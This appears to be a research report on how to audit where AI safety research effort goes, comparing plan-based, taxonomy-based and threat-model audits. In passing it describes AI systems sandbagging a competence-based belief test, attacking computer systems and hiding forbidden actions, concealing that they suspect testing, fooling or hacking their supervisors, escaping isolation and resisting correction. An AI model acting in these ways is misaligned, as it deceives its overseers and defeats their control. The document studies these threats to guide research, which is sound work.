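If foundational research has a 5% chance (*q*) of leading to a new plan that raises the odds of success from 50% to 60% (*P*′), it adds half a percentage point to the overall odds. But nobody can estimate *q* or *P*′ well for a plan that doesn't exist yet.

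### Three agendas and the steps they might serve

Researchers in agent foundations want definitions of agency and similar concepts that support theorems about any capable agent, whatever its design. In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved such a theorem in *General Agents Contain World Models*. It states that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings, and that an observer can recover that model from the agent's choices alone.

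As a rough example, suppose the observer wants to know how likely the agent thinks a button press is to open a door. The observer asks it to choose between two goals, one where the door opens at most *k* times in 100 presses and one where it opens more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it switches from the second goal to the first when *k* reaches about 70, then according to its model, each press has about a 70% chance of opening the door.

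The toy plan has no step for this, but *s*₃ might use it, since knowing what an AI expects would help people judge whether to trust it. That use is still a long way off, because the observer recovers the agent's beliefs but not its goals, and the proof covers only fairly simple environments that the agent can observe completely. The proof also assumes the agent is competent, so an AI could defeat the test by choosing badly on purpose.

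John Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda starts from the hypothesis that different minds studying the same world will form many of the same concepts. People might then be able to find their own concepts inside an AI and direct it towards them. Wentworth and David Lorell define a "natural latent", a variable Λ that captures what several parts of the world have in common. For two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, it has to meet two conditions:

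- Once you know Λ, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.
- You can work out Λ from *X*₁ alone or from *X*₂ alone.

If someone flips a bent coin 2,000 times and records the results in two batches, the coin's bias roughly meets both conditions. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first, and either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias closely.

In *Natural Latents*, also from 2025, Wentworth and Lorell considered two agents that make the same predictions using different internal variables. They proved that the two conditions guarantee that one agent's variables can be translated into the other's, even with small errors. This could help with the step the toy planner left out, which is reading an AI's intentions from its internal workings. But the theorem requires both agents to make the same predictions, and an AI far more capable than people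 would make better predictions than they do.

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is the most ambitious of the three. Kosoy wants a mathematical theory that covers both people and AIs, defines what it means for one agent to be aligned with another, and yields formal requirements for training. Theories of learning often assume the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, but a real agent is much smaller than its world and can't hold a complete description of it. Kosoy therefore allows hypotheses that leave some details unspecified. A hypothesis about the weather might put the daily chance of rain between 30% and 50% and allow any value in that range, even the least convenient one for the agent.

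In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Alexander Appel and Kosoy worked out how well a learner can do with hypotheses like these. Regret is how far the learner falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. They identified the conditions under which average regret shrinks reasonably fast. They didn't address how much computation the learner would need, so engineers can't yet use the result. It would fit best under a step for proving that a training process works, but the toy plan has no such step.

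### The case that plans undervalue theory

In July 2022 Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, went through about a dozen proposals and asked whether each, if it succeeded on its own terms, would solve a problem he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will spread quickly to new domains, but whatever kept it aligned in training won't spread with them. His analogy is that evolution shaped people to have offspring, but they invented birth control once they became capable enough.

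Soares's test case is an AI that converts as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define, and this AI wouldn't need to accept correction. Soares still thinks nobody knows how to build it, because after the sharp left turn it would pursue something else. A proposal to train truthful AI has the same problem with a harder target, since what counts as truthful depends partly on what the AI's operators understand.

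Most of the proposals failed. One would train a second system to report what the first knows. Soares objected that this assumes an AI gains its abilities slowly through training. Humans got most of their abilities from culture, and if an AI made a similar leap, the second system might no longer understand it. Another proposal would divide AI into many narrow services, which he thought avoided the problem instead of solving it. Wentworth's agenda passed, as did the work of Kosoy and of Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI-supported theorist, but Soares was not optimistic about any of them. He wanted more interpretability research but thought people were aiming too low.

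Soares considered the problem "normally hard" and was pessimistic mainly because so few people were working on it. A hundred largely uncorrelated attempts would give him some hope, even if he doubted each one. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, for example, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With five attempts, it would be about 10%.

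His review is itself an audit that checks agendas against one problem, the sharp left turn, so it shows neglect only if that problem is real, which he didn't try to prove there. He also wrote most of the dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding them in important ways. One defender of the second-system proposal found his objection too vague to be helpful. An auditor who doubts the sharp left turn can still borrow his method and ask what problem an agenda would solve if it worked. This gives theoretical work credit that it can't get when an audit only checks it against a list of steps.

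Unlike Soares, who had a problem in mind, the philosopher Kyle Stanford worries about possibilities that nobody has thought of. Scientists often accept a theory because it is better than the rivals they have considered. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to think of serious rivals that fitted their evidence just as well and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, proposed that every part of the body passes on its features by sending particles to the reproductive organs. On Stanford's reading, Darwin never really considered that parents and children might be alike because both had developed from the same inherited material.

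Planners who choose the best plan they can think of are making the same kind of inference. But Stanford's argument doesn't indicate which research would reveal the missing plan, so it supports variety in general better than it supports agent foundations in particular. Some philosophers reply that modern science has far more researchers than Victorian science did and searches the alternatives more thoroughly. That reply applies poorly to alignment theory, where some agendas have only two or three people working on them.

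Research can also be underfunded even when everyone agrees it is valuable. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), the economist Richard Nelson pointed out that the results of basic research are hard to predict and often prove useful in unexpected places. A company pays the whole cost of a project but captures only part of the benefit, so it will reject some projects that are worth more to society than they cost. A company with many products captures more of the benefit because it is more likely to have a use for an unexpected result. Du Pont, one of Nelson's examples, let the chemist Wallace Carothers study long molecules without a product in mind, and the work led to nylon.

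A philanthropic funder doesn't need to capture the benefits of research, so Nelson's argument doesn't apply to it directly. But a plan-based audit can bring the problem back by counting only the benefits to one plan, as a company counts only the benefits it can capture. Suppose a theory of abstraction costs 3 units and would be worth 1 unit to each of eight developers, each with its own plan. Eight auditors who each looked at one plan would reject the theory, even though it is worth 8 units in total.

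### A search for neglected approaches

AE Studio, an American software company, runs a programme it calls the "neglected approaches" approach. Its staff search directly for promising ideas that few people are pursuing, rather than committing to one agenda. They also build prototypes and work with theorists who need engineers.

One result is self-other overlap, a method that draws on research into human empathy. The researchers train a model so that its internal activity is similar when it processes a statement about itself and a matching statement about someone else. They hope this will make deception harder, because a deceiver has to treat itself and others differently. In a test they published in December 2024, the model has to recommend one of two rooms to a would-be thief who doesn't know which one contains an expensive object. The training reduced deceptive answers from 73.6% to 17.2%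 in the model Mistral 7B and from 100% to 9.3% in the larger Gemma 2 27B.

This test is narrow, uses models that are weak by today's standards, and is odd in that the honest answer helps a thief. But it shows what a search outside existing agendas can produce. Now that the method exists, an auditor could list it under a step for reducing deception, but few planners starting from that step would have thought to research empathy. The programme favours ideas that engineers can try out quickly, so it is less likely to help with agendas such as Kosoy's, where the hard work is mathematical.

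### When no step means no use

Some research matches no step in a safety plan because it isn't useful. People have worked on agent foundations for more than a decade without producing a method that AI companies commonly use to train or test their models. MIRI, which started much of this work, concluded in early 2024 that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It turned to policy and public communication, and parted with its agent foundations team later that year.

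Soares had already estimated that research like Kosoy's and Garrabrant's would take a century at the previous decade's pace. He thought early breakthroughs, or having fifty people instead of three to six, might shorten this. If progress were proportional to headcount, fifty people would need 6 to 12 years. That might fit the ten years of Greenblatt's Plan A but not the few months of Plan C, and theoretical progress is rarely proportional to headcount anyway. A planner with a short lead can therefore have a good reason to leave this research out.

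Plans can also create a demand for theory, as AISI's did for complexity theory and learning theory. The proofs about debate describe an equilibrium, in which neither debater can gain by changing strategy, so a developer needs some reason to believe that training reaches one. According to *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, learning theory can show this only for convex problems, where, roughly speaking, a learner that keeps going downhill will always reach the lowest point. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem. The team has hopes for singular learning theory, which is closer to how neural networks behave. It might also show what change in the training data would bring out a particular behaviour.

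AISI's list even includes the search for a formal definition of honesty. Debate rewards correct answers, which is a stricter requirement than honesty. With a formal definition of honesty, debate might work with less stable arguments and fewer resources. So a plan-based audit can show a need for conceptual work if the planner has noticed that a concept is missing. It still wouldn't show a need for natural latents, because no claim about debate depends on them.

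An auditor who is unsure about an agenda could ask its researchers which step their work would add or change, and what evidence would make them abandon the agenda. For natural abstractions, there are fairly good answers. The work would add a step for finding human concepts inside an AI, and its main hypothesis would be seriously weakened if capable networks trained separately on the same data shared few concepts. An agenda whose researchers can't answer either question might still be valuable, but a funder would have little basis for judging it.

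### Anthropic's 18-month horizon

Short horizons also affect research that many plans include. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that this could succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful. Twenty months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

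One reason is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that people can learn less from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. This failure, which the toy planner assumed would not happen, makes tools for reading internal activity more urgent. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is going better.

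*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translator. One copy of a model puts internal activity into words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the words alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings by other means. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

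Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly and measure its progress on.

Each decision makes sense for the team that made it, and Anthropic's team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise. But an auditor who adopted the same 18-month horizon would not count the loss of the older research as a gap. Two months before Anthropic's announcement, Cammarata argued that the prospects for understanding networks' mechanisms may be far better than people feared. If so, two leading teams have cut back on this research just as it has become more promising, and someone else may need to fund it.

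### Does AI make theory cheaper?

Foundational research would fit into shorter plans if AI could do it quickly. In October 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers. Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* reports that AI proved it a few weeks later.

Some problems in alignment theory can also be stated exactly. AISI's team mentions the computational no-coincidence conjecture, which is roughly that if a circuit has a very surprising property, there is some manageable piece of evidence that the property isn't an accident. An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might well settle this conjecture too. But nobody can ask it to prove a theorem about honesty until someone has defined honesty, and a poor definition can spoil a proof, as happened with the new debate rules.

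Suppose that finding definitions takes up a fraction *f* of the time in a research programme and proving theorems takes up the rest. If AI makes the proofs *k* times as fast, the whole programme becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*).

If *f* is one half and *k* is 100, the programme goes only about twice as fast, and Soares's century becomes 50 years. If *f* is one tenth, it becomes about 11 years.

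This is too pessimistic in one respect. Fast proofs should also shorten the search for definitions, because mathematicians often discover that a definition is wrong by proving something absurd from it. A researcher could write twenty definitions of an agent and learn within a day which ones imply that a rock has goals.

Checks can't show that a definition that passes them captures what people care about. A formal definition of honesty might pass every check anyone thought of and still allow an AI to mislead people by leaving things out. Someone has to notice that gap, and an AI trained on problems with checkable answers may not be good at it. A funder who expects AI to do most of the proving should therefore look for researchers who are good at judging definitions, even if they have proved few theorems.

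## What do audits based on a taxonomy find, and what do they lose?

An auditor who sorts research by area can include a category for agent foundations even if no safety plan uses that research. If everyone working in that area quit, the next edition of the audit would show the loss. Researchers have published several audits of this kind, some covering thousands of papers, so there is more evidence about their strengths and errors than about those of plan-based audits.

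### What the auditors counted

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* covers the widest range of technical agendas. Arb Research, which produces it, searched a year of preprints, forum posts, link collections and Twitter up to November 2025 and sorted about 800 links into some 70 agendas. According to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, the staff started with more than 3,000 candidate links. The language model they used to filter and sort these made systematic omissions, so they went through a more loosely filtered set by hand. They spent only about two hours on each entry and aren't specialists in most of the subjects, so they asked 50 researchers to check the parts closest to their own work.

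Adding up the entries in each section gives these totals:

| Section | Listed outputs |
|---|---|
| Black-box safety (understanding and controlling how models behave) | 222 |
| White-box safety (interpretability) | 202 |
| Evaluations | 183 |
| Theory | 65 |
| Multi-agent work | 62 |
| AI companies' own outputs | 54 |
| Using AI to align AI | 25 |
| Safety by construction | 13 |

The three largest sections hold nearly three-quarters of the 826 entries. The total slightly overstates the amount of work because the staff listed some papers under more than one agenda.

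An earlier, narrower audit covered only what the leading AI companies publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Improving human feedback was the subject of 31 papers, interpretability of 19, keeping models reliable on unusual inputs of 10, and safety evaluations of 9. The remaining 11 papers were spread across five other approaches, and there were none on multi-agent safety and control.

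Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, focused more on AI products that people already use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Using a language model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety or reliability and sorted them into eight categories. They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to particular risks, such as "misinformation" and "hospital".

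The largest recent count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Language models sorted the papers by title and abstract and identified 2,182 as safety research, in 19 areas. Safety research rose from 0.5% of all papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Interpretability, attacks that test models' defences, and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers.

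Three of these audits give figures for both interpretability and control:

| Audit | Period | Safety items | Interpretability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 | 24% | 0 |
| Silva | 2020 to 2025 | 2,182 | 35% | 2 |
| *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* | Year to November 2025 | 826 | 24% | 22 |

Interpretability is a large part of the field in each audit, but one audit shows little or no work on control and another shows a fair amount. Each figure can be right for what that audit counted. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper that was explicitly about control, and it came from outside the three companies. Silva counted only conference papers and gave each one a single main area, so a paper on control could have ended up under monitoring or safeguards. The Shallow Review includes preprints and blog posts. A funder who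 saw only the conference count could easily conclude that almost nobody was working on control.

### Work that no plan calls for

Google DeepMind's planners assume that the current paradigm will continue, so their plan gives an auditor little reason to ask what would happen to today's safety methods if the paradigm changed. The Shallow Review lists a research agenda, with seven outputs, that addresses part of that question. The agenda's researchers worry that tools for reading a network's internal activity will stop working if later AI runs on something very different, such as brain-like hardware. They are looking for ways to infer a system's goals that don't depend on how the system is built.

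The Shallow Review also lists research that could matter after the handoff. The AI2040 roadmap has no step for finding out whether faults shrink or grow as AIs build their successors. The Shallow Review has two agendas close to that question, with 12 outputs between them. One studies how an aligned system might modify itself into an unaligned one, and the other develops ways for AIs to supervise stronger AIs and track changes in their behaviour. The review also has a "graveyard" for inactive agendas, so readers can see when people have given up on one.

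An audit can reveal an empty category only if someone listed it beforehand. Delaney and colleagues chose their categories before sorting the papers, using published agendas, earlier taxonomies and advice from experts. One of their main sources was ARCHES, which had called for multi-agent research. If they had grouped the 80 papers by similarity instead, they would have had nine categories and no sign that multi-agent safety was missing.

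They also asked which gaps the companies were likely to fill without outside help. For each approach, they considered whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. They expected companies to do more work on control if outsiders showed it was promising. That prediction has held up well, since the 2025 review lists all three companies among the groups working on control.

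They were more pessimistic about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them. They thought companies might avoid this work because it could attract bad publicity or new regulation. This prediction looks weaker now, because OpenAI's 2025 outputs include research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave on one narrow task makes it misbehave much more widely.

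Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with a set of risks from deployed AI, including misinformation, persuasion, and errors in medicine and finance. None of the papers on AI's influence over people's behaviour covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots, although people had already sued a chatbot company over both. These harms don't require very powerful AI, so a safety plan written for very powerful AI is unlikely to include them.

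Silva looked for research on harm to Black people. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Some papers that Silva classified as ethics research had found that safety measures cause harm. For example, filters for toxic language can disadvantage speakers of African American English. A developer that read only safety research could miss this side effect of its own methods, and an auditor working from a plan to prevent an AI takeover would have no reason to look for it.

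The definitions account for part of this result. Silva's instructions to the language model placed most work on social bias under ethics, so little of it could be classed as safety research. Silva acknowledges this and also uses measures that don't depend on the label, such as the words each abstract uses for the harm. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety.

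Audits based on a taxonomy also miss work that audits based on a plan would find. The Shallow Review leaves out misuse, policy, indirect risks and most work on restraining AI capabilities. It would therefore exclude much of the research needed to verify an international slowdown, while an auditor using *AI 2040* would look for that research. Even within its scope, the Shallow Review mostly covers "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone could already write a paper about, so it would omit a promising idea that exists only in private notes.

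### Changing headings and missing papers

Categories can change faster than the research they describe. In 2024 the Shallow Review's main division was between "control" and "understanding". In 2025 the staff replaced it with "black-box" and "white-box", split and merged many agendas, and added sections, including one on multi-agent work. They warn that the taxonomy is specific to that year. A funder who compared the two editions might mistake a new heading for a new area of research.

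The totals are just as hard to compare. The number of links rose from about 300 in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, but the staff estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would add only 60 links. The staff say they looked harder in 2025, and that probably explains most of the other 440.

Individual entries also contain mistakes. A commenter from AE Studio, the company that searches for neglected approaches, found that its entry listed three outputs with correct links but titles that did not exist. The entry also cited a critique that seemed to be invented, with a placeholder for a web address. The staff had used language models to extract details and format entries, which may be how the false titles got in. The commenter recognised the false titles at once because they were supposed to be the company's own work, but an outside auditor would probably have counted them as three papers.

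Other errors affect the counts directly. The outputs under capability evaluations include two works that appear twice and a funder's call for proposals. The agenda called "Debate" has six outputs, but five works with "debate" in their titles appear under a different agenda, on using existing models to align others. Some of those five may also be among the six. An auditor who counted only the works under the "Debate" heading could easily underestimate the amount of work on debate.

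Delaney and colleagues had to correct the first version of their study because an error in their code had excluded some relevant papers. Commenting on *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a post about the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind wrote that the dataset missed about half of the interpretability work his company had published in the period. He listed three missing papers, two blog posts, and two more papers that would count under a broader definition.

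Delaney replied that the team had searched for certain keywords in titles and followed links from the companies' websites, and that neither method had found the papers. He declined to add Conmy's papers because adding papers for only one company would make the comparison with the others unfair. That is reasonable for comparing companies, but it doesn't help a funder who wants to know what research exists.

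The omission hardly affects the overall picture here, because adding all five papers would raise interpretability's share from 24% to 28% and leave it the second-largest category. A missing paper matters much more in a small category, where it can change the count from zero to one. Delaney and colleagues admit that their zero for multi-agent safety understates the companies' work. Google DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate, but their search missed it. The audit is therefore least reliable for categories with few papers, which are the ones a funder most wants to know about.

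Strauss and colleagues noticed a large omission in their own data. An OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions had about 13,000 citations, but their dataset seemed to contain only an earlier version with none. Including those citations would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters and strengthened their conclusion that companies dominate the field. They also took some of their Anthropic and OpenAI papers from Delaney and colleagues' dataset, so the two audits may share some omissions.

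Even an accurate count of papers can be a poor measure of effort. The Shallow Review lists six outputs for safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and six for Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. An auditor who counted only papers would report equally little work in both areas, but the review estimates that more than 100 people work on safeguards and three on Kosoy's agenda. Companies have good reasons not to publish all their work on safeguards, since attackers could use it.

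Ryan Greenblatt wrote in the same discussion that counting papers isn't a good strategy, and Stein-Perlman calls it crude because it ignores how good the papers are. An alternative is to count new researchers' projects. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) sorted the projects at four training programmes by theme to show which areas the field was preparing people to work in. Such a count could reveal a change of direction before any papers appear, but it also ignores quality.

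### The order of the work

Better searches and headcounts would fix many of these errors, but they would not reveal the hidden dependencies that worry AISI, so the auditor would still not know which research has to come first.

Suppose a developer wants to run a powerful model in a secure datacentre, with a monitor that detects hidden goals. The developer needs four pieces of research to do this. The times and paper counts in this example are invented.

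| Research | Must wait for | Years needed | Papers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: build test models with known hidden goals | Nothing | 2 | 40 |
| B: find a tool that detects those goals | A | 1 | 15 |
| C: turn the tool into a reliable monitor | B | 2 | 25 |
| D: design the secure datacentre | Nothing | 3 | 5 |

Researchers can work on D at the same time as the others, so the whole programme takes

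*T* = max(*a* + *b* + *c*, *d*) = max(2 + 1 + 2, 3) = 5 years,

where each small letter is the time that piece of research takes.

Money spent on A now would help more than money spent on D, provided that extra researchers could speed A up. If extra money let researchers finish D in two years instead of three, the developer would still wait five years for the monitor. Cutting six months from A, B or C would reduce the wait to four and a half years. An auditor who counts papers would recommend D, because D has only five papers and A has the most.

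The timing of a grant also matters. Researchers can do little work on C until B is finished, three years from now. A funder who saw that C had fewer papers than A might immediately hire a team for C, which would then have to wait, instead of funding A first.

Low counts are still useful, but they are better for finding work that nobody has started than for ranking areas where some people are already working. If nobody worked on D, the developer could never finish. D can start up to two years late without delaying the programme, but each further month of delay adds a month to the total.

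D would also matter more if its length were uncertain. Suppose D has a 70% chance of taking three years and a 30% chance of taking seven. Cutting six months from A then saves 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 years on average, because it helps only when D is short. Cutting six months from D saves 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 years. A is still the better choice, but D would be better if its chance of taking seven years were above 50%. The paper count would then have given the right answer by luck.

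### What a taxonomy would have to record

The Shallow Review contains some of the information an auditor would need. Its entries often explain how an agenda would make AI safer, and many estimate the number of people working on it. They also have "see also" links to related agendas. For example, the entry on unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) links to data filtering and interpretability. But the links don't show which agenda, if either, depends on results from the other.

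A few entries describe a dependency in words. Guaranteed-safe AI, for example, aims to prove that a system's outputs meet a safety specification. According to its entry, this requires solving the "ontology" problem of how to match an AI's concepts with people's, but not the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions addresses the ontology problem. If the entry is right, guaranteed-safe AI can't succeed until research like Wentworth's does, even though the review puts the two agendas in different sections.

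To let an auditor use such information, the staff would have to record it for every agenda. Each entry would need:

- the results it requires from other agendas, and whether it can't proceed without them or would merely go faster with them;
- a range of estimates for how long the work would take;
- how far additional people could shorten it;
- the safety goal that the work is meant to serve.

With about 70 agendas, there are 70 × 69 = 4,830 possible ways for one agenda to depend on another. Most of these dependencies would not exist, and researchers could identify many of the rest from their own experience. But the Shallow Review had only about two hours for each agenda, which is probably too little to find its papers and also work out its dependencies. It uses a tree structure, which shows that one agenda is a kind of another but not that one must come first. The Shallow Review says a richer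 structure may follow.

Even when a taxonomy's headings are in a sensible order, research doesn't have to follow it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides research on building trustworthy systems into defining a system's purpose, building it, and verifying that it works as specified. An engineer working on a particular system would follow roughly that order, but researchers can develop verification methods long before anyone has built the system they will be used on.

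Delaney and colleagues warn that their audit isn't enough to identify good funding opportunities. They list other things a funder should consider, including how promising the research is, whether it might cause harm, and which institutions are best placed to do it. The list doesn't include whether other research has to wait for the research being considered.

Even a complete set of links would contain guesses. In the example, researchers might learn that they can find a good detection tool without first building test models. The total would then fall from five years to three, because B and C together take three years, and so does D. Finishing D early could then help, but only if B or C also went faster. Nick Cammarata argues that researchers can skip untangling neural networks. If he is right, that is a real case of a step that seemed necessary but wasn't.

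Some links also exist only because of the plan. A developer who relied entirely on containment would need only D, so extra money for the datacentre would shorten the programme immediately. Another developer might already have a secure datacentre and need only the monitor. Both could sort the same papers under the same taxonomy headings and correctly reach opposite conclusions about D.

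## What do audits based on threat models find, and what do they miss?

The two developers disagree about the datacentre because they have different plans, but both fear a powerful model with hidden goals. In an audit based on threat models, auditors start from fears like this one and work out which research would prevent each harm or detect it in time. For example, a model might copy itself out of a datacentre. Research on secure hardware could prevent this, and tests of whether models can replicate themselves could give a warning.

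### Thirteen core problems

In *Orthodox Problems*, part of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, Arb Research counts how many of the review's 2025 agendas address each of 13 core problems. Three of the problems concern a "pivotal process" ("rescue" in the table below), a course of action that would be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

| Core problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training generalise badly to new situations | 29 |
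| A superintelligence can fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are complex and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| AIs with very different goals will all tend to seek resources and protect themselves | 8 |
| An AI kept in isolation might get out | 8 |
| An AI with a goal has reasons to resist correction | 6 |
| A rescue should be fair to everyone | 4 |
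| Someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| An AI with a humanlike mind is not necessarily safe | 3 |
| People may be too limited to bargain over values with a superintelligence | 3 |
| A rescue may itself require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| A rescue may need a plan too complex for people to check | 0 |

One agenda can count towards several problems. Unlearning, for instance, counts towards software hacking, escape from isolation and humanlike minds. The counts add up to 128, and the three problems with the highest counts account for 62% of that.

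The low counts are the most informative. The review's taxonomy has no heading for research on what to do if someone else deploys an unsafe system first, so an auditor who looked only for headings with little research under them would not have noticed that three agendas address this problem.

The high counts are harder to interpret, because they include every agenda relevant to a problem, whether or not it is making progress. Suppose that each of the 29 agendas on goals that generalise badly independently has a 1% chance of solving the problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁹, or about 25%. Three agendas with a 10% chance each would do slightly better, at 27%.

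### How reliable is a zero?

The 13 problems come from *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, which David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, published in August 2023. Dalrymple paired each problem with a solution from his own programme, Safeguarded AI. There, a powerful AI inside a secured computer would have to prove that its plan meets a formal safety specification. People would check the specification, which should be far simpler than the plan, and separate software would check the proof.

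This is Dalrymple's answer to plans that are too complex for people to check. The Shallow Review lists the same kind of work under guaranteed-safe AI, so by his account the count for that problem should be at least one, and no other problem should have a zero either, because he proposes a solution to all 13.

A sceptic could argue that the zero is justified. One commenter on Dalrymple's list doubted that the proofs were possible even in principle, because a realistic model of the world has too many states to check. Dalrymple replied that a computer could find sound limits on the probability of disaster, but that these might be too loose to justify using the plan. A funder who wanted to fill the gap would need to know whether the Shallow Review's staff shared the commenter's doubts or overlooked the connection.

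*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists no core problem for some large areas of work. One is iterative alignment, the usual practice of adjusting a model to improve its outputs, which employs more than 500 people by the review's estimate. Another is control, even though it seems relevant to several rows of the table. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, the entry for capability evaluations, an area with more than 100 people, lists the problems they help with as "none; a barometer for risk". That is fair in the sense that measuring a danger doesn't remove it, but an auditor who wants to know whether anyone would detect a threat has to count these evaluations.

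The count for someone else deploying first is low partly because the Shallow Review leaves out policy. Dalrymple's solution to this problem is a worldwide limit on the computing power that developers may use, enforced through monitoring, and the review would not count most work on such a limit. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, one researcher described work on collective intelligence that was aimed directly at this problem and at fair rescues, but was "not really" technical AI safety. A funder who can pay for policy work should not assume that only three groups are working on the problem.

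### A list that came from a plan

The Shallow Review describes the 13 problems as belonging to "one particular view of the field". That view is clearest in the three problems about a rescue, which include the two with the lowest counts (1 and 0). Someone who expects safety to come from gradual improvements by many developers doesn't expect a powerful AI to carry out a rescue, and so has little reason to study how to check its plan. Those two counts may therefore be low more because few researchers expect such a rescue than because researchers neglect a problem they recognise.

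Dalrymple's list also omits harm from several obedient AIs. In the toy field, the auditor with a list of threats noticed that only two people were studying such harm. Using Dalrymple's list, the same auditor would have had no row for it and so would not have reported the gap.

In the comments, a reader raised another omission, AI-powered propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane, and said it seemed almost impossible to rule out with a formal specification. Dalrymple answered that his design would prevent this from happening by accident, and that the deliberate version came under the problem of someone else deploying an unsafe superintelligence. That row would then cover both a race between developers and an attack on a whole population's sanity. As in the fault tree studies, people can think of a missing danger and still lose sight of it by putting it under an existing heading.

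### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) offer a much broader list in *The AI risk repository*. They collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them into 24 subdomains, which they suggest organisations use as a checklist. About eight of Dalrymple's 13 problems would fit in a single subdomain, AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with people's. The other subdomains include privacy, fraud, environmental harm and the welfare of AIs.

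Slattery and colleagues also compared each framework with their 24 subdomains, in effect auditing other people's threat lists. The average framework covered eight, and the most comprehensive covered 20. Only 7% of the frameworks, or about five, included risks from interactions between AIs, and only two included AI welfare. Merging a few lists would not reliably fill these gaps, because five frameworks chosen at random would have about a 30% chance of including risks from interactions between AIs and a 13% chance of including AI welfare.

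The repository doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is. To find out, Saeri and 187 co-authors surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trends, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Because so many risks meet that threshold, the ranking by expected harm is more useful for setting priorities. MIT's Sloan business school lists the top five as dangerous capabilities, competitive pressures, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information.

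AI that pursues its own goals, the main subject of Dalrymple's list, is not in the top five. The five-year horizon may be one reason, since many people expect that danger to grow as AI becomes more capable. A threat list can therefore reflect the short time horizon of the people who rank the threats, as a plan-based audit reflects the planner's.

The two lists give an auditor quite different gaps:

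| Subject | Dalrymple's 13 problems | MIT's 24 subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| Goals that generalise badly | 29 agendas, the highest count | Part of a larger subdomain |
| Rescue plans too complex to check | 0 agendas | No clear place |
| Competition between developers | 3 agendas | Own subdomain, in the experts' top five |
| False information | No row | Own subdomain, in the experts' top five |
| Harm from interactions between AIs | No row | Own subdomain, in 7% of frameworks |
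| AI welfare | No row | Own subdomain, in 3% of frameworks |

The columns measure different things. The Shallow Review counts research agendas, whereas Slattery and colleagues count the frameworks that mention a risk. A risk that appears in most frameworks could still have nobody working on it.

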